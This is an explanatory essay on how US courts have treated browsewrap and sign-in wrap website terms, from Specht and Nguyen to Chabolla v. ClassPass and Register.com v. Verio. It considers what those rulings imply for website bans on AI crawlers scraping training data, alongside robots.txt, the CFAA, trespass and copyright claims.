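# How courts have treated browsewrap terms, and what that implies for restrictions on scraping

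## How a website's terms can bind a visitor, and what else can stop a scraper

A browsewrap agreement is a set of terms that a website's owner posts behind a link and intends to bind anyone who uses the site. The visitor never clicks "I agree" and often never notices the link. Since about 2000, American courts have been deciding when such terms form a contract, mostly in disputes between companies and their customers. Many of the terms forbid scraping, the automated copying of content from web pages, so these rulings now also concern AI developers, who collect much of their training text by scraping.

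Suppose a news site lets anyone read its recent articles without an account. A link to its terms of use appears in small grey type at the foot of each page, beside the privacy policy, and a clause some way into the terms forbids automated copying. The site also has a robots.txt file, in which the publisher lists the pages that crawlers (programs that move from page to page and download what they find) may visit. Despite the ban in the terms, this file excludes only one named crawler and admits all others. Older articles are behind a login, and readers tick a box to accept the terms when they open an account.

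Real sites are often just as inconsistent. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) collected the terms and robots.txt files of 1,895 heavily visited, mostly English-language websites to test whether AI agents obey them. The terms of 1,525 sites forbade scraping, but 1,024 of those sites had no matching ban in robots.txt. Another 101 sites forbade it only in robots.txt. The sample excluded sites with conditional restrictions, so websites as a whole are probably even less consistent than these figures suggest.

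Since 1994, website owners have used robots.txt files to ask crawlers to stay off all or part of a site, but compliance is voluntary. The line "User-agent: *" followed by "Disallow: /" asks every crawler to stay off the whole site, and replacing the asterisk with a crawler's name limits the request to that crawler. In *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the internet standard that now defines the convention, Koster, Illyes and colleagues describe rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and add that these "are not a form of access authorization." They advise owners who want to control access to use a security measure such as a password, and warn that listing a page in the file makes its address public.

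### Offer, notice and assent

A contract formed online, like any other, needs an offer of terms and an acceptance of them. In the consumer case *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, started from the ordinary rule that people can accept an offer by conduct as well as by words. Conduct counts as acceptance only if the person intends it and knows, or has reason to know, that the other side may take it as agreement. A reader who opens an article on the news site intends to open it, but it is much more doubtful whether she has any reason to think the publisher will treat her reading as a promise not to scrape. Most arguments about browsewrap are about whether visitors have such a reason.

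Lawyers ask what notice the visitor had of the terms. Actual notice means that the visitor knew of them, perhaps because the site's lawyers had sent a letter quoting them. Inquiry notice means that the site showed the terms clearly enough for a reasonable visitor to have known to look, whether or not this visitor did. If a site cannot prove actual knowledge, the Ninth Circuit has required both "reasonably conspicuous notice" and some action, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows assent. Type size, colour and the position of the link affect whether notice is conspicuous.

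Notice and assent are separate questions, because a visitor can know a site's terms without agreeing to them. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) explains that continued use usually supplies the assent, because someone who knows the conditions and keeps using the site when they could have left has functionally accepted them.

Atkinson, who teaches business law at the University of Texas, goes on to argue that this should catch most AI crawlers. A crawler that copies every page of a site copies the terms page as well, and because the crawler is only a tool, its operator then has actual notice, however obscure the link. The obvious objection is that nobody at the company has read the page. Atkinson replies that people are bound by terms they have not read or understood all the time. That is true of someone who has clicked "I agree", but there the click supplies the assent. For a crawler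 on open pages, the argument has to draw both knowledge and agreement from the act of downloading, and it fails on its own terms if the crawler skipped the page. (Atkinson would treat deliberate skipping as notice too.)

### From browsewrap to "I agree"

Courts sort online agreements by how much a visitor must do to accept them. The categories below follow the Ninth Circuit's descriptions in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a dispute over a gym subscription, and are ordered from no act of agreement to the most explicit.

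| Type | What the visitor does | Courts' usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | Uses the site, with the terms behind a link | Consistently decline to enforce |
| Sign-in wrap | Does something else, such as signing up, on a screen stating that this accepts the linked terms | Depends on the notice and the action |
| Clickwrap | Clicks a button or ticks a box that says "I agree" | Routinely enforce |
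| Scrollwrap | Scrolls through the full terms before being able to click to agree | Usually enforce |

In *Berkson v. Gogo* (2015), the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York surveyed the decisions and found that courts had generally enforced browsewrap "only against knowledgeable accessors, such as corporations, not against individuals." Mann and Siebeneicher (2008) explain the difference in *Just One Click*, a study of online retail contracts. A shopper may visit a store's site dozens of times without noticing its terms, but a business that repeatedly scrapes a rival's data is likely to know that the rival objects.

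The labels are less settled than the table suggests. A box marked "I agree" beside a link to the terms is clickwrap under the definition in *Berkson*, because the visitor must click but need not view the contract. *Chabolla* describes clickwrap as terms presented in a pop-up screen, and sign-in wrap as a link plus some action that may bind the user, so the same box could fall under either heading. Goldman (2025), in a commentary on *Chabolla* titled *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, called the taxonomy "trash" and urged courts to abandon it. *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), a law review survey of California decisions, suggests more mildly that the categories may be losing their usefulness, and finds no uniform standard of notice in the state. The labels are best read as shorthand for how strong the evidence of notice and assent is likely to be.

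Mann and Siebeneicher went through the purchase process at the 500 largest online retailers in early 2006 and graded each on an eight-step scale of assent, with pure browsewrap at the bottom. Only 61 sought any consent beyond browsewrap, and by Mann and Siebeneicher's most generous estimate just 28 had enforceable contracts. They explain that every extra box complicates the purchase and may lose a sale, while the terms bring the retailer relatively little. A publisher that depends on casual readers and search traffic has, if anything, more reason to avoid putting obstacles in front of visitors. The count is twenty years old and covers only retailers, but Atkinson still describes browsewrap as "by far the most common form" of presenting terms, though without giving a count.

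### Why the case law is about arbitration

Most published decisions on online terms concern arbitration clauses, in large part because of procedure. A customer sues a company over, say, a subscription charge, and the company replies that the customer accepted website terms that send every dispute to a private arbitrator and rule out class actions. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a federal judge must enforce a valid arbitration agreement that covers the dispute, so the judge first has to decide whether the customer's clicks or browsing formed an agreement. If the judge decides they didn't, the company can appeal immediately, as ClassPass did. A ruling on whether a scraper accepted a site's terms does not ordinarily carry its own right of immediate appeal.

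Appellate courts have developed a large body of law on the design of online notices and buttons, with consumers in mind. In *Berman*, the Ninth Circuit explained its test as a way "to avoid the unfairness of enforcing contractual terms that consumers never intended to accept." A company whose business is running crawlers has little claim to the same sympathy. But it can still argue that the test, as written, requires an unambiguous act of assent, and that fetching a page is not clearly one.

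### Claims that need no agreement

*Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024), a guide for social scientists, states that a website's operator generally has to show a valid agreement, a breach of it and resulting damages to win a contract claim. Such a claim works only against people who agreed to the terms, so operators usually add other claims that also apply to people who did not.

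The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a US statute that prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. It carries criminal penalties and also lets private parties sue. A website's operator must prove the unauthorized access and a loss of at least $5,000, Brown and colleagues note, and courts look at how the site technically controls access. Someone who broke into the news site's archive without an account could be liable without ever having seen the terms. Someone who copied the open articles probably would not be, since courts have mostly read the statute as leaving public pages alone. A subscriber who used a valid password to copy the entire archive might also avoid liability, because courts have treated access through a valid account as authorized. A contract, by contrast, can restrict both the subscriber and the visitor to open pages, even without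 technical barriers, provided that each of them agreed to it.

Trespass to chattels is a state-law claim for interfering with someone's property, in this case their servers. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the scraper must have entered the system without authorization and damaged it or impaired its operation. A crawler that overwhelms a small site fits this description, but one that fetches a page every few seconds from a large site may have no effect beyond adding entries to a log. A contract claim does not require any strain on the servers, but the operator still has to identify some harm, which can be difficult when the information was already public. Brown and colleagues cite a court's finding that a non-profit group had not harmed the social network X by scraping public information for advocacy.

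Copyright protects original expression against copying, and it binds everyone, with or without notice. But the plaintiff must own the copyright, and many platforms do not. When Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in June 2025 over the use of its users' posts, it made no copyright claim because, as Ropes & Gray point out, the posts are not Reddit's. Copyright also does not protect facts such as prices, and it allows some unlicensed copying as fair use. Whether training a generative model qualifies as fair use is disputed. Terms of use can forbid copying anything on the page, including prices and other people's posts, and they make no exception for fair use. This breadth also makes them vulnerable to copyright preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims for equivalent rights. To survive, a contract claim may need an extra element beyond the copying itself.

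The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also bans circumventing technical measures that effectively control access to a copyrighted work. Ropes & Gray list access controls, login requirements and anti-bot systems as possible examples. The site operator must prove that such a barrier existed and that the scraper got around it. Terms of use are not a technical barrier, so a crawler that ignored the terms in the news site's footer would not have circumvented anything. A crawler that defeated the login to reach the archive could be liable even if the crawler's operator had never been shown the terms.

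Because of these limits, a publisher has little to sue on except its terms when a slow crawler copies its open articles, bypasses no technical barrier and has a plausible fair-use defence. Ropes & Gray describe contract as the primary legal tool for owners who want to control the scraping of public pages, now that courts have narrowed the CFAA. But contract is awkward to rely on there, because visitors to public pages have done the least to agree to any terms.

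### What AI training changes

A program built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1993 crawled the web, following links from page to page, to measure its growth. Search engines later did the same to build their indexes, and most site owners welcomed the crawlers because they brought readers. AI developers crawl the same pages to train chatbots, and owners object that these chatbots may answer readers' questions without sending them to the site.

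AI developers also copy far more than a rival firm copying one database. Atkinson writes that the most capable models require copies of billions of pages. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies about three billion pages a month and gives them away, and developers add to it with their own crawlers. A single researcher can now work at a scale that would once have needed a search company. Lawenda (2026) crawled 3,445,751 reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for *Who sets the consent signal?*.

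No person could read the terms on all the sites a large crawler visits. If browsewrap does not bind the operators of crawlers, most scraping of the open web falls outside contract law, as Atkinson observes. If it does, a developer may have entered into an enormous number of contracts that no one at the company has read.

Fewer sites address the matter in their terms than this suggests. Lawenda found that 67.8% of the German sites linked to a terms page or legal notice, but estimated that fewer than 0.1% of sites in any of the five countries had an opt-out from AI training or text mining on such a page. ScrapeBench's figure of 1,525 out of 1,895 is higher partly because Lawenda's tally would not include a general ban on automated copying, and partly because the two studies examined different kinds of sites. Large, professionally run sites restrict crawlers far more often than ordinary ones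 do. An audit of training collections that Lawenda cites found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, against 3.4% of a random sample. The terms most likely to end up in court therefore belong to a fairly small group of publishers and platforms whose text AI developers particularly want.

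## Consumers and unseen terms: Specht v. Netscape to Chabolla v. ClassPass

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people who had downloaded a free program from Netscape's website sued the company, alleging that the program sent it information about their downloads. Netscape invoked an arbitration clause in the program's licence. The web page mentioned the licence terms only below the download button, where users had to scroll to see them, and the button worked whether or not they did. The Second Circuit held that this did not put consumers on inquiry notice of the terms, so clicking the button did not bind them to the licence. In a line that the Ninth Circuit later quoted, the court called conspicuous notice and unambiguous assent "essential if electronic bargaining is to have integrity and credibility."

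Barnes & Noble's terms were easier to find. Its online shop had a "Terms of Use" link in the bottom left-hand corner of every page, and in the checkout the link was green, underlined and close to the buttons a buyer had to press. The plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit's *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014) had ordered a tablet and sued when the shop cancelled the order. He had not clicked the link or read the terms, which provided that anyone using the site is "deemed to have accepted" them. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Browsewrap Agreement Held Unenforceable Against Consumer Due to Insufficient Notice* (2014), the retailer argued that the link's position gave him notice and that his continued use of the site counted as assent.

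The court ruled for Nguyen even though it was prepared to treat the link as conspicuous. A link on every page, even one close to the buttons, was not enough "without more," because the site did not ask him to agree or warn him that using it counted as agreeing. The judges left room for enforcing terms on a site that explicitly displays such a notice. They also rejected an argument that Nguyen must have understood such links because his own website had similar terms. *What's a Browsewrap*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, complained that appellate judges were now micromanaging web design.

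Courts still follow *Nguyen* when a website presents its terms only through a footer link. In *Valiente v. Nexgen Global* (2025), a consumer submitted a form on a company's website and later sued over telemarketing. The company relied on a "Terms of Use" link at the bottom of the site. The Eleventh Circuit found no agreement under either California or Florida law, as TCPAWorld's *NO CLICKWRAP* (2025) reported.

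### The two-part test

Most later decisions apply the test from *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), which requires conspicuous notice and an unambiguous act of assent unless the site can prove that the user actually knew of the terms. Fluent, the marketing company that owned the website in *Berman*, offered gift cards and free samples to people who entered their contact details, then used the details in telemarketing campaigns. One plaintiff, Stephanie Hernandez, saw a screen that greeted her by name, asked her to confirm her zip code and showed a large green button reading "This is correct, Continue!" A sentence in tiny grey type between the zip code and the button began "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions."

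The notice failed because it was barely legible, because larger text and bright graphics drew the eye elsewhere, and because its link, though underlined, was the same grey as the words around it. The judges reasoned that users should not have to hover over plain-looking text to find a link, since the site's owner controls the design and can easily make links obvious.

The judges found no assent either. A click on "Continue" shows only that the user wants to continue, unless the page explicitly states that clicking counts as agreement to the terms. They gave an example of wording that would have worked: "By clicking the Continue >> button, you agree to the Terms & Conditions." Fluent's notice mentioned mandatory arbitration, but the judges gave that no weight because the question was whether Hernandez had accepted any terms at all.

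The defendants also tried to prove actual knowledge of the terms. After losing in the trial court, they cited testimony from the plaintiffs' depositions. The appeals court refused to consider it because the defendants had taken it two months before the ruling and chosen not to submit it. Had they submitted it in time, the size and colour of the type might not have mattered.

### ClassPass's three screens

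In January 2020, Katherine Chabolla paid $39 for a one-month trial subscription to ClassPass, which gave her credits to spend at gyms and studios and renewed at $79 a month. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed the gyms and started again about a year later, and she sued under California consumer law. ClassPass asked the court to send her to arbitration. Before paying, she had gone through a landing page that did not mention any terms, then three screens that each had a notice linking to them, in small grey type with "Terms of Use" in blue.

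| Screen | Notice | Button she pressed | Majority | Judge Bybee, dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: email address | Clicking "Continue" or "Sign up with Facebook" means agreement | "Continue" | Too easy to miss | Easy to see, with the wording *Berman* asked for |
| 2: name | "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use" | "Continue" | Ambiguous, as no button read "sign up" | Imperfect but clear enough |
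| 3: payment | "I agree to the Terms of Use" | "Redeem now" | Did not state that the click meant agreement | Clear to anyone who had just entered a card number |

The notice on ClassPass's email screen was adequately worded but poorly placed. It appeared below the Facebook button, and the Ninth Circuit majority thought that a user who had typed in an email address would press "Continue" without reading further. The notices on the other two screens were closer to the buttons, but the majority did not decide whether they were conspicuous, because their wording was inadequate anyway. On the payment screen, a question about gift cards came just before the notice, so "Redeem now" could have meant redeeming a gift card.

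ClassPass asked the judges to consider the three notices together, since a customer who passes three is more likely to have seen one. The judges replied that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one." Chabolla's click on the email screen, for example, could not count as agreement to a notice she had not yet reached.

Courts also ask whether a transaction implies a continuing relationship, because customers are more likely to expect terms when it does. ClassPass invited people to "join" and described a "membership," but it also promised "no commitments" and did not ask for a username or password. The majority found this evidence evenly balanced, which did not help ClassPass because it had the burden of proving an agreement.

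Judge Jay Bybee counted 107 words on the email screen, 18 of them in the notice, which was centimetres from the button. A year earlier, in *Patrick v. Running Warehouse*, the same court had enforced terms linked in green below a "Place Order" button, although the notice there didn't match the button either and used the word "submitting". Bybee asked what Chabolla could have thought was happening when she entered her card details and pressed the last button.

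Chabolla evidently thought she was buying a subscription, and the majority accepted that she knew she was enrolling in something. The judges disagreed over whether a court may infer from context that she was also accepting terms, as Judge Bybee argued in dissent, or whether the page must say so explicitly. Bybee's view is closer to how courts treat agreements made in person. The majority's view makes the party that wrote the page bear the risk of confusion, and ClassPass could have avoided the dispute with one clearer sentence.

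### The rule that a page must explain the click

The Ninth Circuit applied the rule even more strictly in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (April 2025). JustAnswer connects people with experts who answer their questions. The plaintiffs paid between $1 and $5 to ask a question, and under the site's terms that payment enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The company had redesigned its payment page several times, so the court examined each version.

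An early version showed the notice in pale text on a grey background, some distance from the button. The next version fixed the contrast, but the notice was still small and badly placed. Later versions had a pre-ticked box beside a sentence beginning "I agree," and the user pressed "Connect now." The judges did not need to decide whether this sentence was conspicuous, because it did not state that pressing the button would mean agreeing to the terms. "Even strongly implicit advisement isn't enough," they wrote. They noted that the result might have been different if users had ticked the box themselves, because that would have been clickwrap. The texts and emails that some plaintiffs received after paying didn't help JustAnswer either, because they arrived too late and did not look like contracts.

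Judge Ryan Nelson wrote the court's opinion and a separate one arguing that *Berman*, the precedent he had just applied, was mistaken. He accepted that a site must give reasonable notice, though he thought his court had become too particular about how links look. He objected mainly to the requirement that a site explicitly explain what a user's action will mean. He argued that ordinary contract law looks to what each side could reasonably infer from the other's words and conduct, and that no such explanation is required in a paper transaction. In *Edmundson v. Klarna* (2023), the Second Circuit enforced a notice that began "I agree" and had no "By clicking" clause, and it thought California law allowed this. "We got it wrong, the Second Circuit got it right," Nelson wrote. He urged the court to revisit *Berman*, or at least not to extend its rule to other states.

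His doctrinal argument is strong. *Berman* started from the ordinary rule about conduct, and an explicit sentence is only one way to give a user reason to know how others will interpret a click. But the requirement of an explicit sentence is the easiest part of the test to predict and to satisfy, since a company can comply by adding a "By clicking" clause.

ClassPass asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear its case, according to Crowell & Moring's *ClassPass' Petition for Rehearing Will Tell the Future of Sign-In Wrap Agreements*. NFIB's *Chabolla v. ClassPass Amicus Brief* (2025), from a small-business lobby, argued that the majority had contradicted the court's own decisions on nearly identical facts. In August 2026 a California trial judge was still applying *Chabolla*. The Ninth Circuit has since accepted an imperfect notice, however. The law firm Kilpatrick reports that later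 in 2025 the court found assent where a user had ticked a box beside the words "Agree to both the Service Agreement and Privacy Policy," and did not treat the colour of the link as decisive.

### Other appeals courts

Eleven days after *Chabolla*, the Fourth Circuit enforced terms that the Ninth Circuit would probably have rejected. Rohan Dhruva and Joshua Stern had subscribed to CuriosityStream, a documentary service, and sued it for sharing their data with Meta. According to the payment page, subscribers agreed that they had "read our Terms of Use." The link to the terms was orange, and the button read "Sign up now." The trial judge had found the link visible enough but saw no clear notice that clicking the button meant agreeing to the terms.

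In the Fourth Circuit's *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream, Inc.* (2025), the majority reversed. It quoted *Berman*'s requirement that users be explicitly told what a click means, and found that notice in the linked terms, whose first page stated in capitals that registering signified agreement. Since Dhruva and Stern had notice of the terms, the majority reasoned, they could not claim ignorance of what the terms said about acceptance. A subscription is a contract, and anyone who creates an account and enters a card number should expect some terms to apply.

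If courts extended this reasoning to ordinary browsing, a visible link would be enough to make most browsewrap enforceable, because notice of the link would count as notice of everything behind it, including the clause defining acceptance. Barnes & Noble's terms also stated, behind the link, that using the site meant accepting them. But the Fourth Circuit declined to decide whether use alone could show assent, and repeated an earlier caution that not every use of a website "can reasonably be understood as consent to contractual terms."

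Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented. He pointed out that people are normally asked to read informational documents and to agree to contracts, and CuriosityStream had asked its customers only to confirm that they had read its terms. It had also linked its privacy policy in the same sentence, which made the terms look like another disclosure. He predicted lawsuits over whether "aware of" or "acknowledge" would do as well as "read." A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Fourth Circuit Upholds TOS Formation Despite a Bad Call-to-Action* (2025), called the request to agree "pretty hard to see," and Mondaq's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* described the notice as arguably less conspicuous than ClassPass's. That August the Fourth Circuit enforced the credit bureau Experian's terms, which had been presented much more clearly. According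 to Law360's *2 Appellate Rulings Offer Clickwrap Enforcement Road Map* (2025), bold text beside the form stated that clicking "Create Your Account" meant accepting the terms, and the link was blue.

In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), a divided Eleventh Circuit panel reached the opposite result for a streaming customer. Roger Tejon subscribed to Zeus's video service on a page headed "Choose your plan," with two large red buttons on a black background and, beneath them, an underlined link to the terms in small grey type. He later sued, alleging that Zeus had shared his viewing history with a social media company, and Zeus invoked its arbitration clause.

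The majority, applying Florida law, held that he had no inquiry notice. The link was below the buttons, where a user might never look, and its colour and size matched the text around it. The judges also faulted Zeus for not mentioning arbitration on the page, although the Ninth Circuit had given Fluent no credit for mentioning it. They added that no single design element was mandatory and that a clickwrap would have been better still.

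Judge Elizabeth Branch disagreed, writing that "a reasonably prudent person would not have missed" the link. It was in the centre of a page with little else on it, right beside the buttons. The majority had counted its position below the buttons against Zeus, but Branch thought being close to a button made a link more noticeable, whichever side it was on. She compared two Florida decisions. One enforced terms linked between the login fields and the sign-in button of a Miami Dolphins page, and the other declined to enforce terms linked at the foot of a retailer's long product pages. She thought Zeus's page was much more like the first. She also objected that the majority had relied heavily on cases from outside Florida.

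### How predictable are the results?

In *Chabolla*, Bybee had warned that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results." In April 2026 Judge Orrick, of the federal trial court in Northern California, ruled in *Blackburn v. ClassPass* that ClassPass's terms did bind a customer who had sued over credits she could not redeem. Blackburn had created her account through Facebook in 2019, paid on a checkout screen a few days later, and reactivated her membership in 2023. Orrick found sufficient notice and assent across those screens.

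*Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation*, on Eric Goldman's blog, compares this area of law to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. The post discusses an opinion by Judge Orrick in another case against ClassPass, which involved screens similar to those in *Chabolla* and from about the same time. Orrick didn't cite *Godun*. The sign-up screen's notice referred to signing up with Facebook, while the button read "Continue with Facebook." The Ninth Circuit had rejected ClassPass's name screen in *Chabolla* over a very similar mismatch.

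Some of the differences were larger than they look, though. Blackburn's checkout notice began "By clicking the Redeem now button, I agree," an explanation missing from Chabolla's payment screen. Chabolla had typed in an email address and had little reason to read past "Continue," while Blackburn pressed the Facebook button, which had the notice just below it. These differences don't excuse the mismatch in wording, but a judge applying *Chabolla* carefully could have used them to tell the two cases apart.

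xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had the explanatory wording and still lost. Austin Skaggs sued it in May 2026, alleging that it had disclosed users' private queries to third parties. xAI asked to move the case to Texas, relying on a clause in its terms about where customers must sue. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused in August. Grok's sign-up page, as PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, describes it, offered four sign-up buttons on a black screen. Below them came a line for people who already had accounts, then empty space, and at the very bottom a grey sentence with the links in white: "By continuing, you agree to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy." Freeman thought a new user would stop at the line about existing accounts. She also found that white links did not stand out from light grey text.

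On the chat page, a similar sentence treated sending a message as agreement. xAI's lawyers described it as "directly beneath the query box." Freeman replied, "Nothing is directly beneath the query box except a lot of empty space." Skaggs had called the chat page browsewrap. Freeman classified it as a sign-in wrap because visitors who sent no message would not have agreed to the terms, but Skaggs still won. xAI cited earlier rulings enforcing its terms or those of the social network X, but in two of them the plaintiffs had conceded that they had seen the terms. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the screens might just have passed before *Chabolla* but considers them clearly deficient now.

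The label on the chat page made no difference to the result, which supports Goldman's complaint that the "-wrap" categories don't help decide cases. In Goldman's account of *Chabolla*, the majority settled on "sign-in wrap" and then asked the usual two questions about notice and assent. Bybee's dissent described the terms in *Patrick* as browsewrap, although the customer had to press a button beside a notice. But the labels can matter where states use different ones. Florida recognizes only clickwrap and browsewrap. As the Eleventh Circuit states Florida's browsewrap rule, courts ask whether the link was conspicuous or the buyer actually knew of the terms, with no separate requirement that the page explain what a click means. A very prominent link might therefore be more likely to bind a buyer in Florida than in California.

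The results are fairly predictable at the extremes. A bare footer link did not bind a consumer in any of these cases, and companies that make customers tick an "I agree" box seldom lose. For designs in between, the Ninth Circuit's rule about wording is strict but clear, and it explains the outcome in *Nguyen*, *Berman* and the later *Godun* pages. Whether a court will find the terms visible enough is much harder to predict. The panels in *Chabolla*, *Dhruva* and *Tejon* each split two to one. The Sixth Circuit enforced Rocket Mortgage's terms in 2026, and Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) contrasts that ruling with *Tejon*.

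State law doesn't explain much of this disagreement. The Fourth Circuit saw no relevant difference between California and Maryland law, and the parties in *Godun* told the court that California, New York, North Carolina and Florida law were materially the same. Judges are mostly guessing what an ordinary user would notice. Eric Goldman objects that they cite no evidence for those guesses, and *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation*, a post on his blog, makes the same complaint about both the majority and the dissent in *Tejon*. Showing Zeus's page to a few hundred people and asking what they had seen would have produced better evidence than either opinion offered.

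### What a scraper could borrow

A company sued for copying open pages would first cite *Nguyen*, which held that a link at the foot of each page does not create an agreement, even if the link is easy to see. *Godun* would also help, because fetching pages without logging in involves no button with a notice that clicking it means accepting the terms. An AI developer whose own website forbids scraping might cite the court's refusal in *Nguyen* to infer that Nguyen had notice of Barnes & Noble's terms just because his own site had terms.

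The rest of the consumer case law is harder to apply to scrapers. In *Berman* the Ninth Circuit tied the standard to a reasonably prudent Internet user, "not to the expert user," and in *Chabolla* it stressed how widely online shoppers vary in technical skill. A firm that builds crawlers is about as expert as a visitor can be. Much of the analysis also depends on what a person would notice on the page. A crawler downloads the page's code, in which pale grey text is as easy to read as black, so judges will have to decide whether a visibility test makes sense for software.

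The two-part test also applies only when the site cannot prove actual knowledge. A scraping company's employees can be questioned under oath and a court can order it to hand over emails, and courts have been readier to enforce terms against businesses that knew of them. Even without that evidence, the context may count against the company. Freeman thought that Skaggs's repeated use of Grok should have led him to expect terms, and a company that sends a crawler back to the same site every day has at least as much reason to expect them. But that expectation did not make up for a notice Skaggs was unlikely to see.

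## Automated visitors that know the terms: Register.com v. Verio

Verio, a company that sold website design and hosting, admitted in court that it knew the terms it was breaking but argued that it had never agreed to them. In *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found that this defence would probably fail, because a company that keeps taking data after learning the conditions has accepted them. The ruling is consistent with the decisions against Netscape and Barnes & Noble, because the consumers in those cases had not read the terms.

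### Verio's daily queries

Register.com was one of more than fifty companies that registered internet domain names for customers. Its contract with ICANN, the non-profit that administers the domain name system, required it to keep a free public directory called WHOIS. The directory listed each customer's name, postal address, telephone number and email address.

Verio tried to reach people who had just registered a domain name, because they might well want help with a website. From late 1999 its software downloaded the list of all .com, .net and .org names every day and compared it with the previous day's list to find the new ones. The software then looked up which company had registered each new name and queried that company's directory for the owner's details. Verio's sales staff contacted the owners by email, post and telephone within days. Some owners thought the calls came from Register.com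 and complained to it.

Every answer from Register.com's directory came with a notice that began "By submitting a WHOIS query, you agree" and prohibited using the data for mass unsolicited email. From April 2000 it also prohibited mass marketing by post and telephone. Register.com's lawyers wrote to Verio in May, and Verio stopped the emails but refused to stop the other marketing. Register.com sued in August. In December the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial.

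Register.com's notice differed slightly from browsewrap because it set out the terms in full instead of linking to them. But visitors did not have to click to accept, and the terms arrived with the data, so a first-time visitor had no chance to refuse them beforehand. The disputed clause also restricted how Verio could use the data, much as a clause against AI training does.

### The apple stand

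Verio argued that it could not have agreed to terms that it saw only after it had the data. Judge Leval, writing for the court, accepted that the argument would have had considerable force if Verio had sent only one query or a few. But Verio sent many queries every day, and each answer repeated the terms.

Judge Leval compared Verio to a visitor at a roadside fruit stand who bites into an apple and, as he turns to leave, sees a sign pricing apples at 50 cents. The visitor may owe nothing for that apple, since he had no reason to think anyone wanted payment. But if he comes back several times a day, he cannot keep eating free apples just because the sign comes into view only after he takes one.

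Verio also argued that it had read the terms and rejected them. It cited *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*, in which a California court in 2000 found too little proof of agreement because the site did not ask visitors to click "I agree." Leval disagreed, writing that under ordinary contract law, people who take a benefit while knowing the conditions attached to it have accepted those conditions. The visitor to the fruit stand owes 50 cents whether or not he says "I agree." Likewise, Verio accepted Register.com's terms by taking the data.

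On this reasoning, a user who knows the terms and keeps using the site can be bound without clicking to agree. *Specht* did not help Verio, because Netscape's users had visited once and nothing showed that they had seen the terms.

The decision covers less than the analogy suggests, because the judges were reviewing a preliminary injunction and decided only that the trial judge could reasonably think Register.com likely to win. Verio had also conceded that it knew the terms, so Leval did not have to decide whether a company knows terms that only its software has received, which is the harder question for most crawlers.

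### Judge Parker's draft

A third judge, Fred Parker, also heard the appeal. He began writing an opinion that upheld the injunction, changed his mind while drafting it, and could not persuade the other two judges to agree. He died in August 2003, five months before the ruling, and they printed his draft as an appendix.

Parker accepted that Verio knew the terms, but he did not think its queries showed assent. A single query could not show assent, however the notice was worded, because nobody can accept terms before having a chance to read them. Repeated queries were ambiguous, because Verio might have kept sending them in the correct belief that Register.com had to answer. Nobody owned the WHOIS data, and Register.com had promised ICANN to let the public use it for nearly any lawful purpose except mass email. On that view, Register.com proposed the same unauthorized terms every day and Verio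 rejected them each time. Register.com could have required visitors to agree before receiving any data, as a clickwrap does, but it sent the data first.

The other judges replied that Register.com had made its promise to ICANN, not Verio, in a contract that ruled out claims by outsiders. ICANN told the trial court that Register.com's notice broke the promise, but it wanted Verio to use ICANN's grievance process.

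That reply defeats any claim by Verio to enforce the promise. It is less convincing on assent, because Verio could have sent the queries because of the promise even if it could not sue on it. Suppose a landowner who must keep a footpath open to the public puts up a sign demanding 50 cents. A walker who reads the sign and carries on has not obviously agreed to pay. The fruit stand differs because nobody expects the apples to be free.

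An ordinary website falls somewhere between the footpath and the fruit stand. Few site owners have promised to keep their pages open, so the strongest part of Parker's reasoning does not help most scrapers. Scrapers can still use the rest to argue that they fetched pages because they thought anyone was free to read them, and that the site sent each page without first requiring them to accept its terms.

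### What supplied the knowledge in other cases

By the time Leval criticized the 2000 ruling in *Ticketmaster*, the California court had moved closer to his view. Tickets.com, a rival ticket seller, had used crawlers to copy event details from Ticketmaster's site and linked its customers directly to Ticketmaster's event pages. In March 2000 the court dismissed the contract claim because visitors had to scroll down the home page to find the terms, and many would never do so. According to the Internet Library of Law and Court Decisions, an online digest of rulings, the court let Ticketmaster refile the claim with facts showing that Tickets.com knew of the terms and had impliedly agreed to them.

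Ticketmaster tried again, and in March 2003 the court refused to throw the claim out. WilmerHale's *Can Website Terms and Conditions Create a Binding Online Contract* explains that the home page had a notice that users were subject to the terms, although nobody had to click anything. The court compared the site to a cruise ticket with conditions printed on the back. It held that going on to the inner pages after learning of the conditions could form a contract, and that a court could sometimes presume that knowledge. It left for trial whether Tickets.com actually had it. Ten months later, Leval treated the point as settled, writing that Tickets.com "knew full well the terms."

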